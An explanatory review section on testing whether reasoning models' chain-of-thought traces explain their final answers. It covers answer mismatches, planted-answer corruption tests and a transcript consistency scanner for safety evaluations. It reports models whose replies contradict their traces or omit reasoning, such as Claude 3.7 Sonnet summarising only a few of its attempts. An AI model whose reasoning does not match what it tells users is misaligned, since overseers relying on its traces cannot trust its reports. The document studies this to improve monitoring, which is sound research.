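A tester can't get this baseline by switching off a model's thinking mode. Wang and Zhu report that with thinking off, Qwen3-32B still wrote an average of 698 tokens of reasoning per problem on MATH-500 and 1,448 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 2,878 and 6,192 with thinking on. The model had moved a shorter version of its reasoning into the ordinary reply. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 91% with thinking off and 82% with it on, which would be very surprising if it had answered without any working.

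To get an answer without reasoning, the tester has to close the reasoning section, open the answer field and limit the reply to the answer. This is again a forced answer, so the wording can affect it. The tester should save the full reply and check that the answer comes first. If the model writes even a few lines of working before its answer, it has done some of the reasoning that the baseline should exclude.

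## When the reasoning and the final answer disagree

A model's reasoning trace and its reply can give different answers, even when the model has finished reasoning. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, illustrate this with a made-up example using the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. In the trace, the model divides both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, adds 2, and concludes that x = 10. Its reply then gives the intermediate result, 8, as the answer. When a program goes back to the end of the trace and prompts the model for the answer again, the model answers 10.

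A tester can therefore take the decision from three places:

| Output | Answer in the example | How the tester gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion of the trace | 10 | Reads the reasoning |
| Final reply | 8 | Reads what the user receives |
| Re-asked answer | 10 | Adds a new request after the completed trace |

The trace's steps lead to 10, so it passes as an explanation if the decision is 10 and fails if the decision is 8.

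### Traces without a single conclusion

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) asks a model a question and then challenges its answer in eight further rounds. In one case, after being asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the options again and concluded in its trace that C was correct, but its reply gave D.

The study scores the trace and the reply separately. To score the trace, a second model reads it without seeing the question or the correct answer, and returns either an answer letter or "N" for no clear conclusion.

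The "N" matters because many traces don't settle on one option, and a judge that had to return one letter for them would be making up a conclusion. *Beg to Differ* (2025) has a category for traces that end with several options and no preference among them. *CLARity* (2025) describes replies that give an option after the reasoning has ruled out all of them, and replies that give only some of the options the reasoning found plausible.

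A reply can also leave out part of the trace without contradicting it. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to summarise its attempts at an arithmetic puzzle, and its summary included only a few of them. They suggest that training rewards the final result more than an accurate summary of the reasoning. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) offers some support for this. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy in models that handle images or video, but made their reasoning and answers agree less often.

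### Asking again after a completed trace

Yu and colleagues ask the model for its answer a second time. They keep the question and the reasoning, close the reasoning section and add "The final answer is". The model then writes up to 16 tokens under greedy decoding. On five mathematics benchmarks, the new answer matched the original 87.6% of the time when the original was correct and 24.7% of the time when the original was wrong.

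Yu and colleagues use this difference to estimate whether an answer is right. In a faithfulness test, the choice between the reply and the re-asked answer therefore matters most when the model is wrong. A test that keeps only correct answers, as Madsen and colleagues' does, would miss most of the disagreement.

Sampling doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Even when Qwen3-8B used greedy decoding both times, the two answers agreed on 77.1% of MATH-500 problems and 65.4% of problems from Minerva, a set of technical questions. The added words replace whatever the model originally wrote between its reasoning and its answer, so the two answers follow different text. Some mismatches may also occur because 16 tokens are too few for a long formula.

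How researchers ask for the answer can have an even larger effect. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) edited the evidence for a question so that it conflicted with a trace the model had already written. Three models followed the edited evidence 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points more often when a separate call asked for the answer than when they continued from the trace. Removing the trace lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both set-ups, so the models weren't simply ignoring it in the separate call. Asking again can therefore misrepresent what a trace concluded. The researchers kept only cases in which the traces clearly stated the competing answers, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller in ordinary use.

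### Replies that reason further

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether replies follow the trace by changing its conclusion. Because they wrote the new conclusion themselves, they didn't need a parser to find it. They made two kinds of change:

- A bare conclusion states that another option is correct and gives no reasons.
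- An argued conclusion, written by GPT-4o-mini, justifies the other option.

Each of six models then answered from the altered trace in two ways. In an ordinary reply, it could write an explanation before its answer. In an immediate answer, it had to give the answer first. These are the results for three of the models on GPQA Diamond, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B:

| Share of answers that match the altered conclusion | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
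|---|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion, immediate answer | 76.8% | 40.5% | 11.7% |
| Bare conclusion, ordinary reply | 23.1% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| Argued conclusion, immediate answer | 39.1% | 62.6% | 27.7% |
| Argued conclusion, ordinary reply | 19.7% | 42.8% | 21.5% |

With the same traces and the same bare conclusions, the 7B model follows the trace 77% of the time under one reading and 23% under the other. This is direct evidence that the choice of reading changes the result of a faithfulness test.

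The readings differ because an ordinary reply can contain new reasoning. If $T$ is the trace and $G$ is the text the model writes between the trace and its answer, the probabilities of answer $a$ are

$$\text{immediate:}\quad P(a \mid x, T) \qquad\qquad \text{ordinary:}\quad \sum_G P(G \mid x, T)\,P(a \mid x, T, G)$$

The text in $G$ can lead to a different answer from the one in the trace, even though it may look like a summary of the trace. In one example, the question was about a percentage of people from Tunisia, and the altered trace ended with the conclusion that the answer should be B, 39%. QwQ's immediate answer was B. In its ordinary reply, it cited a survey, argued that 39% or more didn't fit the data, and chose A, 24%.

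The immediate answer and the ordinary reply differed on 16% to 51% of GPQA questions, depending on the model, averaged over the two kinds of change. On simpler factual questions from MMLU, they differed on 5% to 22%.

Agreement between the two answers does not establish that the trace alone determines the answer, as Xiong and colleagues say it does. QwQ's two answers agreed on 84% of the GPQA questions, the highest rate of any model, but they seldom matched the altered conclusion. The model may have relied on earlier parts of the trace or answered from the question itself.

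Ignoring a bare conclusion isn't clearly unfaithful either. The reasoning before it still supports the original answer, so a model that follows that reasoning should perhaps reject the conclusion. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models sometimes give the right final answer after corrupted reasoning even when the prompt no longer contains the question. In those cases they can't be solving the problem from scratch, so they must be recovering the answer from what remains of the trace.

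### The answer line in corruption tests

Many tests of causal faithfulness corrupt part of a reasoning trace and measure how much accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the model relied on the corrupted steps, but Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that the result can depend mostly on where the trace states its answer.

Garcia gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems. These solutions typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by swapping arithmetic operators and adding one to numbers. Corrupting the last third can change the final line to "The answer is 25", and a model that copies that line will be wrong whether or not it used the steps.

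To separate the two effects, Garcia removed the answer line and kept the steps. For Qwen 2.5-3B on 300 matched problems, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points with the answer line and 4 points without it. The only accuracies reported for the 76-point drop, 97% and 21%, come from a set of 100 problems. Without the answer line, corrupting the middle lowered accuracy the most, by 6.3 points. A researcher who had tested only solutions with the answer line would have concluded that the last steps mattered most.

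The same thing happened with a 7B DeepSeek model on 100 competition problems. Corrupting the end of the solution lowered the model's accuracy from 69% to 6% when the solution included a boxed answer, and from 54% to 51% when it didn't.

Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line independently. The table shows accuracy:

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
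| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The models use the reasoning steps, but a stated answer often has more influence. Garcia's conclusion that the steps matter far less than the answer line holds when that line is correct, since corrupting the steps then lowers accuracy by at most 5 points. When the answer line is wrong, however, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one.

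Xiong and colleagues count a model that adopts a planted answer as consistent with its trace, while Garcia counts similar behaviour as disregarding the reasoning. A paper that reports how often models follow a trace should therefore state whether that means following the steps or the last line.

### Wrong answer lines and model size

In Garcia's most direct test, every step is correct and only the answer line is wrong:

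| Model | Gives the planted wrong answer | Gives the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The effect is strong in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and almost absent at 32 billion. The three 14B models followed the wrong answer between 6% and 48% of the time, so size isn't the only factor. The rows also come from different versions of the test. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 100% of the time in a version with a more forceful ending. In the version that the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen 2.5 models all received, the rate fell from 59% at 7B to 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B.

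The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

Garcia tested no model larger than 32B parameters, so these results don't show whether the best current models copy a planted answer. But researchers often use small open-weight models for this kind of test because they can control exactly what text goes into them.

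### A rate of 30% or 100%

The 100% rate for Qwen 2.5-7B depends on how Garcia extracted the answers. The model often put a minus sign in front of a number, writing −260 instead of 260, for example. Under exact-match scoring, it counted as following the wrong answer in 30% of cases. When Garcia ignored the sign, the rate rose to 100%. For Mistral-7B, the same correction raised the rate only from 95.2% to 98.0%.

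Garcia points out that Qwen's accuracy with a wrong answer line is 0% under both rules. This shows that the planted line stopped the model from giving the right answer, but not that the model adopted the planted answer. The evidence that it could have used the steps also depends on ignoring the sign, because its accuracy with the answer line removed was 32% under strict scoring and 99% when the sign was ignored. Ignoring the sign seems reasonable, since all 200 replies matched the planted number apart from the sign. Still, readers of a paper that gave only one of the two rates couldn't tell how much of the result came from the scoring rule.

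Removing the answer line can cause extraction problems. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, 94 of 100 answers from Qwen 2.5-7B had the wrong sign, and measured accuracy was 6% before any corruption.

### Reading a solution and writing one

Most of Garcia's experiments give the model a finished solution. One objection is that a model may treat this solution as information to repeat, and behave differently when it works out its own answer.

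To test part of this objection, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 300 problems, and it solved 147 correctly. When it then read those solutions with a wrong answer line, it followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, about as often as with supplied solutions. So it doesn't matter much who wrote the steps, at least for this model. But the model was still reading a finished solution with a wrong answer inserted at the end.

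Garcia also used early answering while the model wrote its own solutions. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on 200 problems was:

| Point at which it had to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any steps | 1.5% |
| After one step | 2% |
| After two steps | 14% |
| After three steps | 27% |
| After the full solution | 56% |

After the first step, one model could correctly answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7B model could answer 4.1% of its own. Garcia concludes that the models do calculate as they write, even though they tend to copy a stated answer when they read.

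That conclusion fits the evidence, though forcing the model to answer before it finishes reasoning may understate what it could do. The conclusion also limits what a corruption test can show. If corrupting a step changes nothing because the correct answer still appears at the end, the model may still have needed that step when it first wrote the solution.

For tests of a model's explanations, Garcia recommends comparing accuracy with and without the reasoning, reporting where the reasoning states its answer, and corrupting every part of the reasoning instead of only one. Repeating the test without the line that states the answer then shows whether the result depends on that line.

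### Sorting mismatches in safety evaluations

Experiments like these need control over the trace, but many evaluators have only saved transcripts. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) proposes checking these transcripts for consistency, which means that the answer follows from the written reasoning. Consistency is weaker than faithfulness, because an answer can follow from reasoning that had no part in producing it.

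A scanner, which is a prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, goes through six types of inconsistency in a fixed order and assigns the first one that fits. Santano tested it on 60 labelled transcripts, many of them edited to contain a particular fault:

| Type, in the order checked | What is wrong | Share the scanner identified |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't address the question | 80% |
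| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer says another | 75% |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores points the reasoning raised | 62% |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | 83% |

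Overall, the scanner had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71, so nearly everything it flagged was a real inconsistency, but it missed 29% of the real inconsistencies. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, precision fell to 0.73 and recall to 0.63.

Santano then scanned transcripts from three models in several safety evaluations. The share flagged as inconsistent ranged from 0% to 26%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 1% on open-ended moral questions and 26% on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text comes from.

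Most of the transcripts counted in these rates were flagged for absent or perfunctory reasoning, and fewer had a reply that contradicted the trace, so the rates do not measure how often such contradictions occur. Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning, which can make a full trace look thin. One of the examples of absent reasoning, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, had an empty reasoning field.

The scanner may also raise false alarms. It passed all 15 consistent transcripts in the benchmark, but with so few, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%, which is more than every reported rate except the 26%. In one published example that looks like a false alarm, the reasoning ends by planning "a brief refusal" and the model briefly refuses, but the scanner flags the transcript because the reply left out a general statement that the reasoning had considered adding.

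### Which answer should count

The main argument for using the final reply is that people act on it. If the trace in the loan example supports approval but the reply is "refuse", the bank refuses the loan. The applicant is entitled to the reasons for that refusal, and the trace doesn't contain them. Users also may not see the trace.

The argument for counting the trace's conclusion as the model's decision is that the written steps support it. In the example with x = 10, the steps solve the equation correctly, and the model makes its error when it states the result in the reply. A tester who wants to know whether each step contributed to the conclusion can treat that copying error as noise. Xiong and colleagues use the trace's conclusion for this purpose in a separate test. They insert a misleading step, let the model finish its reasoning, and check whether the new conclusion fits how the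 model handled that step.

The reply is the better choice for the model's decision when testing whether the trace explains that decision. A decision taken from the trace would automatically agree with it, which would hide the kind of mismatch that misleads users. The trace's conclusion is still worth recording because it shows whether a failure comes from the reasoning or from the step between the reasoning and the reply. Asking the model again can also help. If the new answer matches the trace's conclusion, the original reply may have been a slip, but the new answer is not the one the user received.

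In the Qwen3-32B case, the conclusion in the trace was still C after "Are you sure?", but the user received a different answer. A tester who read only the trace would record no label flip and have no reason to examine the item.
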